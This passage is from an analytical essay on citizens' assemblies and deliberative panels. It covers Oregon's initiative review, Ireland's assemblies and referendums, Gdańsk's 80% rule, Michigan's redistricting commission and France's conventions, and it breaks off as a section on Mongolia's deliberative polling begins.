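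Gastil set out to create a voting cue that busy people could follow without studying the issue. He now calls the statement a "voting aid" because readers take in its content. The later results on voters' knowledge fit that description, but he goes too far if he means that readers ignore the panel's verdict. Voters have good reason to rely on a panel's judgment under Warren and Gastil's own theory of trust, introduced in connection with British Columbia. Omitting the panel's vote from the statement makes it harder for voters to copy, but it also withholds information that a voter with little time might reasonably want.

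### Accuracy

Accuracy matters because a panel's mistakes would reach voters in an official booklet. In 2010 the evaluators found no factual errors in the final statements and could trace every claim to the measure's text or to testimony. The three panellists who supported Measure 73 considered using their side's claim that each dollar spent on prison saves four, but left it out because they couldn't verify it and had seen a much lower figure.

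Earlier drafts contained mistakes, including a large numerical error. Panellists from the opposing side, the organisers and the researchers all checked the arguments and reported problems to the writers. This was good for voters, but the researchers then graded statements they had helped correct. In 2012 they again judged the key findings well supported, and their main complaint was one confusing sentence about the social impact of casinos.

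When the Measure 73 panel turned sceptical, the measure's advocates threatened to walk out and told panellists the issue was too complex for them. Gastil points out that these advocates were asking the whole electorate to vote on the same issue.

The evaluators were also close to the project. Gastil had proposed the idea, and his teams produced nearly all the research on it, though much of it was publicly funded and published in academic journals. *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter Decisions*, a master's thesis by Wubbold (2018), also reaches a favourable conclusion but reanalyses the same teams' data. A voter experiment by researchers unconnected to the review would be more valuable than another summary of existing experiments.

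### How many voters the panel reaches

Awareness of the review rose quickly after the first trial in 2010 and then stopped growing. By the last week of the 2010 campaign, 42% of likely voters were at least somewhat aware of it. In 2012, 52% had heard of it by the time they voted. Gastil's *How a Citizens' Initiative Review Can Improve Elections* gives a range of 51 to 54% for 2012 to 2016 and reports that about two fifths of voters read the statement.

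Voters' own reports of what they read are not very reliable. Among people who had already voted in 2010, 87% said they had used the pamphlet, and three quarters of those said they had read the Measure 73 page. That is 65% of these voters, far more than had heard of the review. Some may have read the page without noticing who wrote it, and others may have overstated how much they read.

In 2010, among people who had already voted, 65% of those aged 40 or under knew about the review, but only 27% of those over 60 did. Awareness hardly varied by party, sex, income or education.

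In the 2012 phone survey of 800 likely voters, about two thirds of those who had read the panel's statements called them helpful. Most voters trusted the panel "a little", about as much as they trusted the official explanatory and financial statements. The survey had a low response rate, and the casino measure's backers had stopped campaigning before election day, which may have made the panel's statement on that measure seem less important.

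Limited readership also shrinks the effect on the electorate. The experiments measured how a statement affects its readers, and most voters did not read one. If two fifths of voters read a statement and it raises their correct answers by 10 points, the average across all voters rises by only 4 points. A change that small could still decide a close vote.

### Money and the pause since 2018

Oregon made the review permanent without giving it a reliable budget. In 2010 Healthy Democracy Oregon raised only enough money for two panels, so it had to choose which measures to review. The 2011 law let the commission accept donations, but not from political committees or from corporate or union treasuries. It also capped the commission's spending from its new fund at $1 for the first two years, presumably as a placeholder, since two panels met in 2012.

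The Secretary of State must print a panel's statement, although nobody is required to fund the panel. The donation rules protect panels from the groups most likely to want to influence them, but they also exclude many of the organisations that usually pay for ballot campaigns. Four months before each general election, the commission must check whether it has enough money, and the law forbids it to hold a review if it doesn't.

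The review has now stopped. The Oregon Secretary of State's *State Voters' Pamphlet Manual* (2026) describes the commission as on hiatus "as of 2018", without giving a reason. The commission's dependence on donations could well be the reason, but that dependence alone doesn't establish it. A 2023 state bill would have abolished the commission, but its sections are still in the state code, and the 2026 manual sets 25 August as the date for panels to file their statements.

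A shortage of measures doesn't explain the long pause. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) counted four on the November 2022 ballot and five in November 2024, although some may not have been initiatives and so not eligible for review. In late June 2026, however, only one petition was on track for that November's ballot, so even a working commission would have had little to choose from.

In 2017, a year after a trial in the state, Massachusetts legislators considered a bill to pay for reviews from the state budget, which would have been a more secure arrangement. But in their large 2023 study, Gastil and colleagues still listed Oregon as the only state that had written the review into law.

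## Ireland, 2012–2026: assemblies, parliament and constitutional referendums

In May 2015 Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, on the recommendation of a panel made up mostly of citizens chosen by lottery. According to *Bridging representative and direct democracy* (Harris, 2018), this was the first time a citizens' assembly's recommendation had won a national referendum. In 2018, on a second assembly's recommendation, voters removed the constitution's ban on abortion. These two results made Ireland the favourite example of people who want assemblies to have more power. But most Irish assembly recommendations never went to a referendum, and by March 2024 voters had rejected three of the six proposals that did.

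In Ireland, parliament and the government decide whether an assembly's recommendation is put to voters, and with what wording. British Columbia's government, by contrast, had promised a referendum on whatever its assembly proposed.

### How a recommendation becomes a referendum

Every amendment to Ireland's 1937 constitution has to pass a referendum. An assembly's proposal can fail or change at each stage before the referendum.

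1. The two houses of parliament, together called the Oireachtas, pass a resolution setting the assembly's questions. A topic the parties leave out usually goes no further.
2. The assembly hears evidence and votes. A simple majority is enough.
3. A parliamentary committee may study the report and make its own recommendations, which can differ from the assembly's.
4. The government accepts, rejects or postpones each recommendation.
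5. Ministers draft an amendment and parliament passes it. They don't have to use the assembly's wording, and they can put off the vote.
6. The voters decide.
7. If the amendment leaves the details to ordinary law, parliament writes them and can narrow what the assembly wanted.

Coalition bargaining matters a lot at the first stage. Labour promised same-sex marriage in its 2011 manifesto, but its larger coalition partner, Fine Gael, was lukewarm, so the two parties sent the question to a new Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2016 Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament, made a referendum on abortion a condition of joining the government. Abortion then went to a new Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair. Participedia, an online database of public participation, suggests that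 the parties left politicians out of this assembly in exchange for putting abortion on its agenda.

The resolution that created the Convention gave the government four months to respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one, required it to say when it expected to hold the referendum, as a minister told the Oireachtas (2013). The government met this deadline for the first report, which it received on 26 March 2013 and answered on 18 July. It answered the last reports only in January 2016, almost two years after the Convention's final meeting, and faced no obvious consequences for the delay. Governments remain free to reject recommendations, though the Institute for Government notes that they still have to explain a refusal.

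### Marriage and the president's age, 2015

The Convention discussed allowing same-sex marriage over one weekend in April 2013. It had received more than 1,000 submissions, and its speakers included a Catholic bishop, adult children of same-sex couples and a gay man who opposed the change. In the final vote, 79% of members supported the change.

A referendum may not have been legally necessary. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2015) explain in *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* that the constitution didn't define marriage as between a man and a woman, so parliament could have tried ordinary legislation. The government probably chose a referendum because it feared the Supreme Court would strike down such a law. The amendment passed on 22 May 2015 with 62% of the vote, on a turnout of 60.5%.

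On the same day, about 73% of voters rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. This proposal also came from the Convention, but with much weaker support. *Outcome of the Irish Constitutional Convention (as of May 27 2015)* (2015), a table on politicalreform.ie, a blog run by Irish political scientists, puts support for a lower age at 50% of members. It also shows that 94% wanted citizens to have a say in nominating presidential candidates. The government rejected that idea, so voters never got to decide on it.

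The 80% threshold that some guides recommend for panels would have stopped the age proposal early. It would also have stopped the same-sex marriage proposal, which fell one percentage point short.

### Abortion: three versions of one proposal

The Eighth Amendment, which voters had added to the constitution in 1983, gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. The Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on it and voted in April 2017. Members voted by 56% to 44% to replace the clause rather than delete it, and by 64% to 36% to allow abortion without restriction in early pregnancy.

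| | Constitution | Early pregnancy | Later in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | Replace the clause with a power for parliament to legislate | On request | Several grounds, including social and economic reasons and serious but non-fatal foetal conditions |
| Parliamentary committee, December 2017 | Delete the clause and add nothing | On request up to 12 weeks | Risk to life or health, and fatal foetal conditions |
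| Referendum and law, 2018 | Replace the clause with a power for parliament to legislate | On request up to 12 weeks | Risk to life or of serious harm to health, and fatal foetal conditions |

The government followed the Assembly on the constitution. The new text reads: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." This made it clear to the courts that parliament could decide the matter, whereas simply deleting the old text might have left that open to challenge. The government's abortion law stayed close to the proposals of the committee, which had dropped the Assembly's most permissive grounds for later abortions. Three committee members who opposed abortion refused to sign even this narrower report and published their own.

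On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted Yes on a turnout of 64%, according to Ipsos MRBI's *Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018). The government had published its plans for the law before the vote, so voters had a fair idea of what would follow.

### Family and care, 2024

The constitution also says the state should try to make sure mothers don't have to take a job and neglect their "duties in the home". The Convention proposed changing this clause in 2013. By 2018 the government preferred to delete it and planned a referendum for that October, but didn't hold one. It later sent the question to a new assembly on gender equality, which reported in 2021. A parliamentary committee suggested wording close to the assembly's, but the government then wrote its own.

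| | Gender equality assembly, 2021 | Government's amendment, March 2024 | Voted No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, without limiting this to families based on marriage | Recognise families based on marriage or "other durable relationships" | 68% |
| Care | Oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community | The state would "strive" to support the care that family members give each other | 74% |

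Leo Varadkar, the prime minister, defended the weaker wording on care by arguing that if the constitution settles how money is spent, judges will make those decisions instead of elected politicians. After the defeat, David Farrell, a political scientist who had led research on the first two assemblies, blamed the government's "dismissive treatment" of the assembly and the committee. Mehr Demokratie's *No in referendums on gender equality* quotes both men.

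Farrell's explanation fits the care vote better than the family vote. Some disability campaigners and carers opposed the care amendment because they wanted a real duty on the state, which the assembly had recommended. But conservatives who wanted to keep the old clause also voted No, and the result doesn't show how many voters belonged to each group. The government's family amendment was closer to the assembly's proposal, but it still lost by more than two to one. Critics complained that nobody could say what a "durable relationship" was. The assembly's wording might have avoided that complaint, although it would also have left the courts plenty to interpret.

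The weak campaign probably mattered too. Nearly every party in parliament supported both amendments, yet only 44% of voters turned out. Large civil-society movements had campaigned for years before the 2015 and 2018 referendums, but no movement of that size worked for the 2024 amendments. Zappone belonged to both earlier movements, and in Ratio's *Citizens' Assemblies and Deliberative Democracy* (2026), the report of a seminar at the Irish embassy in London, she puts them first among her reasons for the assemblies' success. Many confused voters may also have followed the Irish campaign slogan "if you don't know, vote no".

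### What never reached the voters

According to the Citizens' Assembly (2023), 18 of the Convention's 38 recommendations needed a constitutional change. The government accepted six of these. By the end of 2018, voters had decided on three: same-sex marriage, the president's age and the removal of the offence of blasphemy, which passed that October. The six did not include the Convention's proposal on the "duties in the home" clause, but voters decided on a very different version of it in 2024.

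The government also accepted the proposal to lower the voting age to 16 and promised a referendum on it for 2015, but did not hold one that year. In July 2018 it promised one within 18 months and missed that deadline too. It also missed its deadlines for a referendum on letting Irish citizens abroad vote in presidential elections.

Uptake, the share of recommendations that authorities adopt and carry out, depends on when it is measured. politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016) found that the government had accepted only seven recommendations (17%), rejected another seven and "parked" 41% for a future government. The next government then told the Oireachtas (2016) that, beyond what was in its own programme, it had no plans to carry out recommendations its predecessor hadn't accepted, which effectively rejected many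 of the parked proposals.

Two years later, in politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (2018), Farrell was more positive, finding at least some progress in eight of the Convention's ten areas. The biggest gain was in the Dáil, the lower house, which had carried out most of the 12 recommendations on its own reform by changing its internal rules in June 2016. This isn't surprising, since the changes needed no referendum and gave ordinary members more influence. Some of the progress was slight, as Farrell's eight areas include ones where the government had only promised a referendum.

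The 2016–18 Assembly made 49 recommendations on topics other than abortion, including ageing, climate change and fixed-term parliaments. By July 2018 parliament had set up a committee on the climate report, but the government hadn't responded to the other reports. Two of those were only a month old, but the one on ageing dated from December 2017.

Later assemblies dealt with gender equality, local government in Dublin, biodiversity loss and drugs. Most of their recommendations need only ordinary laws or money, so the government and parliament decide on them without a referendum. For example, the drugs assembly of 2023 made 36 recommendations. Its main one was that the state should treat possession for personal use mainly as a health matter, and it narrowly decided against legalising cannabis. A parliamentary committee took up the report in 2024 but had published only an interim report when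 a general election ended its work that November. The next parliament set up another committee. The government that took office in 2020 also promised an assembly on the future of education but left office without holding one.

### What voters knew about the assemblies

Most voters had at least heard of the assemblies. In the week after the 2015 referendum, Elkink and colleagues asked 1,006 adults by phone whether four statements about the Convention were true or false. Of those surveyed, 77% knew that it had recommended a referendum on same-sex marriage, but only 56% knew that ordinary citizens had taken part, and only 12% got all four answers right.

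In an exit poll on the day of the abortion referendum, 66% of voters said they had heard of the Citizens' Assembly (McShane, 2018, *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll*). Those who had heard of it gave it an average trust score of 6.5 out of 10, and even the No voters among them gave it 5.4. Voters as a whole gave most politicians 4.2.

People who knew more about the Convention or the Assembly were also more likely to vote Yes. In 2015 this held after the researchers allowed for age, class, political attitudes and knowledge of the referendum, although knowing about the Convention made no difference to turnout. For 2018, Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The death of conservative Ireland*, tested knowledge with three factual questions about the Assembly. In a model that also included religion, party and views on abortion, each correct answer was associated with about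 40% higher odds of a Yes vote. For someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way, that would raise the chance of a Yes from 50% to about 59%. The effect fell by about half when the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt that learning about the Assembly caused people to vote Yes. The surveys questioned people once, after they had voted, so they can't show whether people learned about the Assembly before deciding how to vote. One of the three statements used to test knowledge in 2018 was the false claim that only citizens who favoured repeal had sat in the Assembly. Among voters who had heard of the Assembly, 21% of No voters believed this, compared with 11% of Yes voters. People who already disliked the Assembly's conclusion would be readier to believe that its members were biased, so the "knowledge" score partly measures hostility. Trust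 in the Assembly made no measurable difference to how people voted once the model included the other factors. This weakens the case for the theory that voters follow a panel they trust instead of studying the issue themselves, but those factors included people's views on abortion, which the Assembly might have influenced.

Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, argues more broadly that assemblies help voters understand the question. She reports that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in 2015 and 2018, against 47% in an earlier referendum on children's rights. The 47% covers only No voters, as she admits. The 90% overstates full understanding in 2018, when 87% of exit poll respondents rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10 but only 51% chose 10, the score for full understanding. Suiter and Reidy (2019), in *Does deliberation Help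 deliver informed electorates*, compare three Irish referendums and find that votes matched people's values more closely when an assembly had come first. But most people already have firm views on marriage and abortion, which alone could explain the closer match.

An experiment before the blasphemy referendum gives somewhat better evidence. Suiter, Muradova and colleagues showed Irish voters information modelled on Oregon's citizen statements, and it improved their knowledge of the issue. Voters didn't normally get such information. The official Referendum Commission explained each proposal but couldn't give arguments for or against it.

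### Did the assemblies win the referendums?

Yes would probably have won without the assemblies, because Irish opinion had been moving for decades. In 1983, 67% voted to put the abortion clause into the constitution, and in 2018 almost the same share voted to take it out. Voters approved the right to travel abroad for an abortion in 1992, and they refused to tighten the ban that year and again in 2002. They rejected divorce in 1986 and accepted it in 1995 by about 9,000 votes. Weekly attendance at mass fell from 90% in 1973 to 48% in 2001, and 30% of voters in the 2018 exit poll went to a religious service every week.

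Church attendance and age were the strongest predictors of the abortion vote. The Yes vote was 38% among weekly churchgoers and 83% among everyone else. It was 87% among voters under 25 and 30% among those over 75. For the marriage vote, Elkink and colleagues compared age groups with the same generations' votes on abortion travel and information in 1992. People aged 18 to 24 in 1992 voted much like others in their forties in 2015, and the generations that had since joined the electorate were far more liberal. This comparison is only suggestive because the referendums asked different things, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

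In the exit poll, 75% of people said they had always known how they would vote on abortion. Another 8% named the case of Savita Halappanavar, who died in 2012 after a hospital refused her an abortion, and 12% decided during the campaign. Only 1% said they decided after the Assembly's recommendations. People are poor judges of what influenced them, and an assembly can reach voters indirectly through the press and the parties. But the winning margin was 33 points, so the Assembly would have needed to sway about one voter in six to change the result.

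The results of other referendums also suggest that an assembly is neither necessary nor enough.

| Referendum | Origin | Voted Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, May 2015 | Convention | 62% |
| Lower age for presidents, May 2015 | Convention | 27% |
| Abortion, May 2018 | Citizens' Assembly | 66% |
| Blasphemy, October 2018 | Convention | 65% |
| Easier divorce, May 2019 | No assembly | 82% |
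| Family, March 2024 | Gender equality assembly | 32% |
| Care, March 2024 | Gender equality assembly | 26% |

The assemblies had a clearer effect on politicians. Same-sex marriage wasn't in the coalition's programme, and Enda Kenny, the prime minister, had avoided giving an opinion on it. After the Convention's vote he endorsed the change fairly quickly, and no opposition party tried to block it. Elkink and colleagues think the size of the majority and the press attention "somewhat forced the hand" of a socially conservative leader. A sceptical reader of politicalreform.ie gave a less flattering explanation, that assemblies provided political cover for referendums smaller coalition partners were already demanding. The two accounts can both be true, since political cover may lead a divided government to hold a vote it would otherwise have put off.

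On abortion, the pressure for a referendum came before the Assembly, because Zappone had made it a condition of joining the government. The Assembly may have had more influence on what the government offered. According to Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018), some commentators thought the members were out of touch when they backed abortion on request in early pregnancy, and opinion polls at the time did show different public views. Politicians had avoided the subject for years, and in 2013 even a very limited law had split Fine Gael. It's hard to imagine them proposing abortion on request up to 12 weeks if the Assembly hadn't done so first, though the liberal parties and the repeal movement might have persuaded them later.

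## Promises and grants of final authority: Gdańsk, Michigan and France, 2016–2026

Irish governments promised to respond to their assemblies' proposals, but never promised to carry them out. In 2016 the mayor of Gdańsk, a Polish port of about 460,000 people, promised to carry out any proposal that at least 80% of the panel supported. Emmanuel Macron made a looser promise to a French climate convention in 2019. Michigan's voters had already gone further in 2018, when they amended the state constitution so that 13 residents picked by lottery would draw the state's electoral districts and the legislature would have no say.

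### Gdańsk's 80% rule

Gdańsk held three panels in 2016 and 2017, first on flooding, then on air pollution, and then on how the city could support civic activity. For the third, according to the City of Gdańsk's *Panel Obywatelski* ("Citizens' panel"), the city invited just over 10,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 447 accepted, and the panel came from that group.

The 80% threshold applied to all panellists, including any who were absent. The air quality panel had 56 members, according to Participedia, so a proposal needed 45 votes, and 12 people could block it by voting no or staying at home. HuffPost's *Civic panel*, a 2016 post about a flood-prevention panel, explains that the threshold was meant to produce a consensus rather than a slight majority. It also protected the mayor, because a proposal that four in five residents support after hearing the objections probably won't cause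 him much trouble.

The promise had little legal basis. Pospieszna and Hoffmann (2026) explain in *Institutionalizing Democratic Innovations in Poland* that neither national nor local law recognises citizens' assemblies, which count as a form of public consultation. In Gdańsk the rules for each panel were an appendix to a mayoral ordinance. The study's supplement, *Comparison of the Rules of Procedure (RoP) in local Polish Citizens’ Assemblies*, covers ten assemblies. The seven later ones, all in other cities, had rules on whether recommendations were binding, but apparently none of Gdańsk's three did, even though the city became known for binding panels.

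Gdańsk wrote down how residents could demand a panel. According to newDemocracy's *Embedding Deliberative Democracy in Poland* (2018), the mayor must consider holding one if 1,000 people sign a petition, and must hold one if 5,000 do, which is about 1% of the population. This procedure for starting a panel is binding, but it doesn't oblige anyone to follow the panel's advice.

Gdańsk appears to have kept its promise well. In *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*, Gąsiorowska (2023) found that the city had carried out about 75% of the recommendations. Almost a quarter were mostly too general to assess, so there were very few that the city clearly failed to carry out. But at least 11% of the recommendations were carried out for other reasons, such as national law or pressure from interested groups, and the city had planned or even finished some of these before the panels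 met. The panels could therefore have caused the city to carry out at most about 64% of the recommendations.

Some of the people Gąsiorowska interviewed said the panels had sped up decisions the city would have made anyway. Others thought officials had used them to win public approval for existing plans, and one called this "a little bit manipulative". The city had agreed to publish an annual report on what became of the recommendations, but she found that neither officials nor outside groups were interested in monitoring them.

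None of this shows how much difference the promise made. A proposal popular enough to reach 80% might have appealed to the city anyway. Comparing what happened to proposals just above and just below the threshold would be a better test than the overall rate.

Gdańsk appears to have stopped holding panels after 2017, since no later one is among the ten in the comparison, which runs to 2023. Paweł Adamowicz, the mayor who made the promise, was fatally stabbed in January 2019, but his death can't explain the lack of a panel in 2018. The 80% rule spread to other cities. Warsaw's mayor made the same commitment to a climate panel, and 49 of its recommendations met the threshold, according to Eurocities' *49 recommendations that sparked the green transformation*. Sopot, next door to Gdańsk, held an assembly on parking in summer 2025, which researchers observed for Adam Mickiewicz University's *Sopot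 Citizens’ Assembly*.

### Michigan's redistricting commission

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census. Where the legislature does this, the majority party can draw districts that help it stay in power. In Michigan, a citizens' petition proposed a different system. Opponents challenged the proposal in court in *Citizens Protecting Michigan's Constitution v Secretary of State*, but it went on the ballot in November 2018 and voters approved it.

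The Michigan Constitution now sets out the selection in detail. Most registered voters can apply. The main exceptions are people who in the past six years have run for or held partisan office, worked as lobbyists or had certain other political jobs, along with their spouses, parents and children.

1. The secretary of state, who runs elections, mails applications to 10,000 random voters and keeps mailing until enough of them apply. Other voters can apply without an invitation.
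2. Applicants swear that they affiliate with one of the two major parties or with neither.
3. The secretary of state draws 60 names from each party's applicants and 80 from the rest, using weights to match the state's population. Half of each pool should be people who applied after getting the mailing.
4. The four party leaders in the legislature can each strike five names.
5. A final draw picks four commissioners from each party's pool and five from the unaffiliated pool.

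The leaders can remove at most 20 of the 200 names and can't add any. This lets politicians block applicants they distrust without choosing the commissioners.

The commission's thirteen members are far too few to represent the public statistically. Even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 27 percentage points, and these members volunteered for a long technical job. The commission's claim to fairness depends much more on its party balance and its ban on politicians.

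A map needs seven votes, including at least two each from the Republican, Democratic and unaffiliated commissioners. Three of the four Republicans, three of the four Democrats or four of the five unaffiliated members can therefore block it. If no map passes, each commissioner can submit one and everyone ranks them all. With 13 maps, a first-place ranking is worth 13 points and a last-place ranking is worth one. The map with the most points wins if at least two commissioners from outside its author's group ranked it in the top half. If no map meets that test, the secretary of state picks one of them at random. A deadlock therefore never returns the job to the legislature, and the prospect of a random map gives both parties a reason to compromise.

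The Michigan commission's map becomes law 60 days after publication without anyone else voting on it. The state supreme court can send an unlawful map back, but only the commission can adopt a new one. The legislature must give the commission funding equal to at least a quarter of the secretary of state's general-fund budget, a guarantee that Oregon's review commission never had.

In a 2018 analysis, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan objected that only other commissioners could hold a commissioner to account. A vote of ten of the 13 commissioners can remove a member for serious neglect or misconduct, but voters can't. The courts, however, can review the commission's work, and they found a serious fault in its first round.

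Black Detroit residents challenged the legislative maps that the commission had adopted in December 2021. On 21 December 2023, in *Agee v. Benson*, three federal judges ruled that the commission had violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by drawing 13 Detroit-area districts (seven state House and six state Senate) mainly on the basis of race. The commission's advisers had told members that the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, called for lower shares of Black voters in these districts. Because the commission has to meet in public, the judges could read transcripts of members discussing race as they adjusted the lines.

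The commission must follow seven criteria in order of priority, and it failed to meet the first, compliance with federal law. The failure shows a risk of giving lay members the final decision. They relied on a few experts for a difficult legal question, and no other body had to approve the maps before they took effect. The remedy left their authority intact, because the commission redrew the districts itself. The court accepted the new House map in March 2024 and the new Senate map that July.

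In January 2024, a month after the ruling, two state representatives introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), which would have abolished the commission and returned redistricting to the legislature. Like any amendment to Michigan's constitution, it needed the voters' approval to take effect.

### France's climate convention

Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after the Yellow Vests protests against higher fuel taxes. Its 150 members met over seven weekends from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to put the results "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them by decree (Duvic-Paoli, 2022, *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies*).

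The convention produced 149 measures in a 460-page report. The environment ministry estimated what each would need.

| Route | Share of the 149 measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | 40% |
| Budget law | 20% |
| Decree or other executive act | 10% |
| International negotiations | 5% |
| Other | about 25% |

The government could enact only the decrees by itself. About 60% of the measures needed approval from parliament, which had promised nothing. Read literally, Macron had offered only to deliver the proposals, although "without filter" was easy to hear as a promise to adopt them.

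Macron broke even the literal terms of his promise within days of receiving the report. In late June 2020 he accepted 146 measures and refused three: a tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The climate law of August 2021 carried out many of the convention's other proposals in a weaker form. The convention had proposed ending domestic flights on routes a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Members had also asked for a referendum on making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. There was no referendum, and the law created a lesser offence with the same name.

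The convention also wanted referendums on two constitutional changes, the new preamble wording that Macron had refused and the addition of environmental protection to Article 1. In December 2020 Macron agreed to hold a vote on Article 1, but under the usual amendment procedure both houses of parliament must first pass the same text. The National Assembly voted for wording under which France "guarantees" environmental protection. The Senate rejected that verb, and the government gave up in July 2021.

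By then, at a follow-up session in February 2021, the members had given the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals, and 2.5 for how far its decisions would bring France towards the emissions target. They were hardly neutral, since the proposals were their own, but they also knew better than anyone what they had asked for.

### Why the counts differ

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports one tally in which the government had rejected 53% of the convention's proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, which leaves about 10% adopted as written. Ministers, meanwhile, claimed that most of the proposals were under way.

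Both can be defended, because so many proposals were only partly adopted. The rule on domestic flights counts as adopted if any limit is enough, as modified if the number of hours matters, and as rejected if the aim was to end most of these flights. The date of the count matters too, since a measure can be in a bill in February and gone by August. Gdańsk adds another problem, because measures that a government had already planned count as adopted even if the panel made no difference.

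Comparisons between countries often use an even cruder measure. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites OECD figures for 55 panels. About four in ten had all their recommendations carried out, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In a Spanish study of 39 participatory processes, only one in ten had all their proposals carried out. Because these figures count whole processes, a convention with 149 proposals falls into the middle group whether the government adopts one of them or 148.

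### The convention on the end of life

France held a second national convention, on the end of life, from December 2022 to April 2023. Its 184 members had a much narrower question than the first, and about three quarters supported allowing some form of assisted dying under conditions. The government presented a bill in April 2024, but it lapsed in June when Macron dissolved the National Assembly. A new version passed the Assembly by 305 votes to 199 in May 2025, more than two years after the convention's vote. The Senate still had to consider it.

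This convention had no "without filter" promise, yet the government turned its main recommendation into a bill, which got further than many of the climate convention's proposals. Having a single question probably helped, as it had in Ireland, because it is harder to quietly dilute one proposal than to drop dozens out of 149.

### What enforces a promise

If Michigan officials fail to set up the commission, the state supreme court must order them to do so. If the legislature withholds the money, the state has to cover the commissioners' costs. Nobody could take Macron to court for breaking his promise, and Adamowicz's promise seems to have been no more enforceable.

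A promise of final authority is much easier to make than a legal grant of it. Michigan's reformers needed more than 315,000 signatures and a statewide vote, while a mayor or president can make a promise in a speech. A promise can also cover a subject as broad as climate policy. Michigan's voters handed over one recurring task, with criteria that a court can apply to the result. It is hard to see how a court could check 149 climate measures this way, or why a parliament would agree in advance to be bound by them.

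No court enforces a political promise, so its force depends on the consequences of breaking it. Two survey experiments give some idea of those consequences by measuring how people react when a government ignores a panel.

Van Dijk and Lefevere surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in the summer of 2020. Most respondents read invented newspaper articles about 50 randomly selected citizens who had recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport. In the articles, the government followed both recommendations, one or neither. Other respondents read that the government had decided without a panel.

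In Ireland, Germann and colleagues presented 1,309 people with a decision on basic income that always went against the respondent's own view. Only some read about a citizens' assembly, and either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Germann later used the same kind of decision to test unrepresentative panels.

The table shows how each group's average rating differed from that of people who read about a decision made without a panel. The Belgian scale ran from 1 to 7 and the Irish one from 0 to 10.

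| | Belgium: fairness | Belgium: acceptance | Ireland: fairness | Ireland: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice followed | +0.64 | +0.45 | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel's advice ignored | −0.64 | −0.53 | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |

In both countries, people rated a decision more favorably when it followed the panel's advice than when it ignored it. In Belgium, ignoring a panel led to worse ratings than having no panel. In Ireland, an ignored panel did no harm and still made the process seem slightly fairer than having none. Trust in the Flemish government moved in the same direction as the other ratings but changed less, falling by about a quarter of a point when the government ignored the panel.

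The studies' designs may explain part of the disagreement. Every Irish respondent got an outcome they opposed, so the panel had always disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it was ignored. The Irish gain from following the panel may therefore arise partly because people accept a loss more easily when a group of ordinary citizens also opposed them. The policies in the Belgian articles were chosen at random, which avoids this problem. But the Belgian sample came from volunteers who were older, better educated and more often male than the population, and the Irish were much more familiar with assemblies.

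Partial adoption, as happened with France's climate convention, also did badly in Belgium, where it lowered ratings by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no panel. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

The Irish study also found that people were about as forgiving when parliament overruled a panel as when voters did so in a referendum. But a referendum by itself raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points, more than a panel did even when the final decision followed its advice. If a government mainly wants the losers to accept a decision, a public vote seems to help more than a promise to a panel.

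Neither experiment tested the effect of breaking a promise. Readers of the Belgian articles learned that the government had no obligation to adopt the panel's advice, and ignoring it still reduced support. Breaking a promise as public as "without filter" could well reduce support more, at least among people who had heard the promise.

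## Mongolia, 2017–2026: a deliberative poll required before amending the constitution

On 9 February 2017 Mongolia's parliament, the State Great Khural, passed a Law on Deliberative Polling. The law requires parliament to hold a deliberative poll before it amends certain parts of the constitution. Unlike Macron's promise to the French climate convention, this is a legal duty, although a narrow one.

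Gombojav Zandanshatar, a member of parliament for the ruling Mongolian People's Party (MPP), sponsored the law. He had been a visiting scholar at Stanford University from 2014 to 2016, according to *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*, an article from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that hosted him. James Fishkin, whose laboratory at CDDRL pioneered deliberative polling, advised on the Mongolian project.

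In 2016 the MPP won 65 of the 76 seats with 45% of the vote, which was enough to amend the constitution on its own, since an amendment takes 57 votes. But it had promised in its manifesto to do so only after "asking the people". Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, explains that the party thought a deliberative poll, a public discussion, a referendum or some mixture of these would fulfil this promise. Odonkhuu is a constitutional lawyer at the National University of Mongolia and became the poll's main critic.

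### What the law covers

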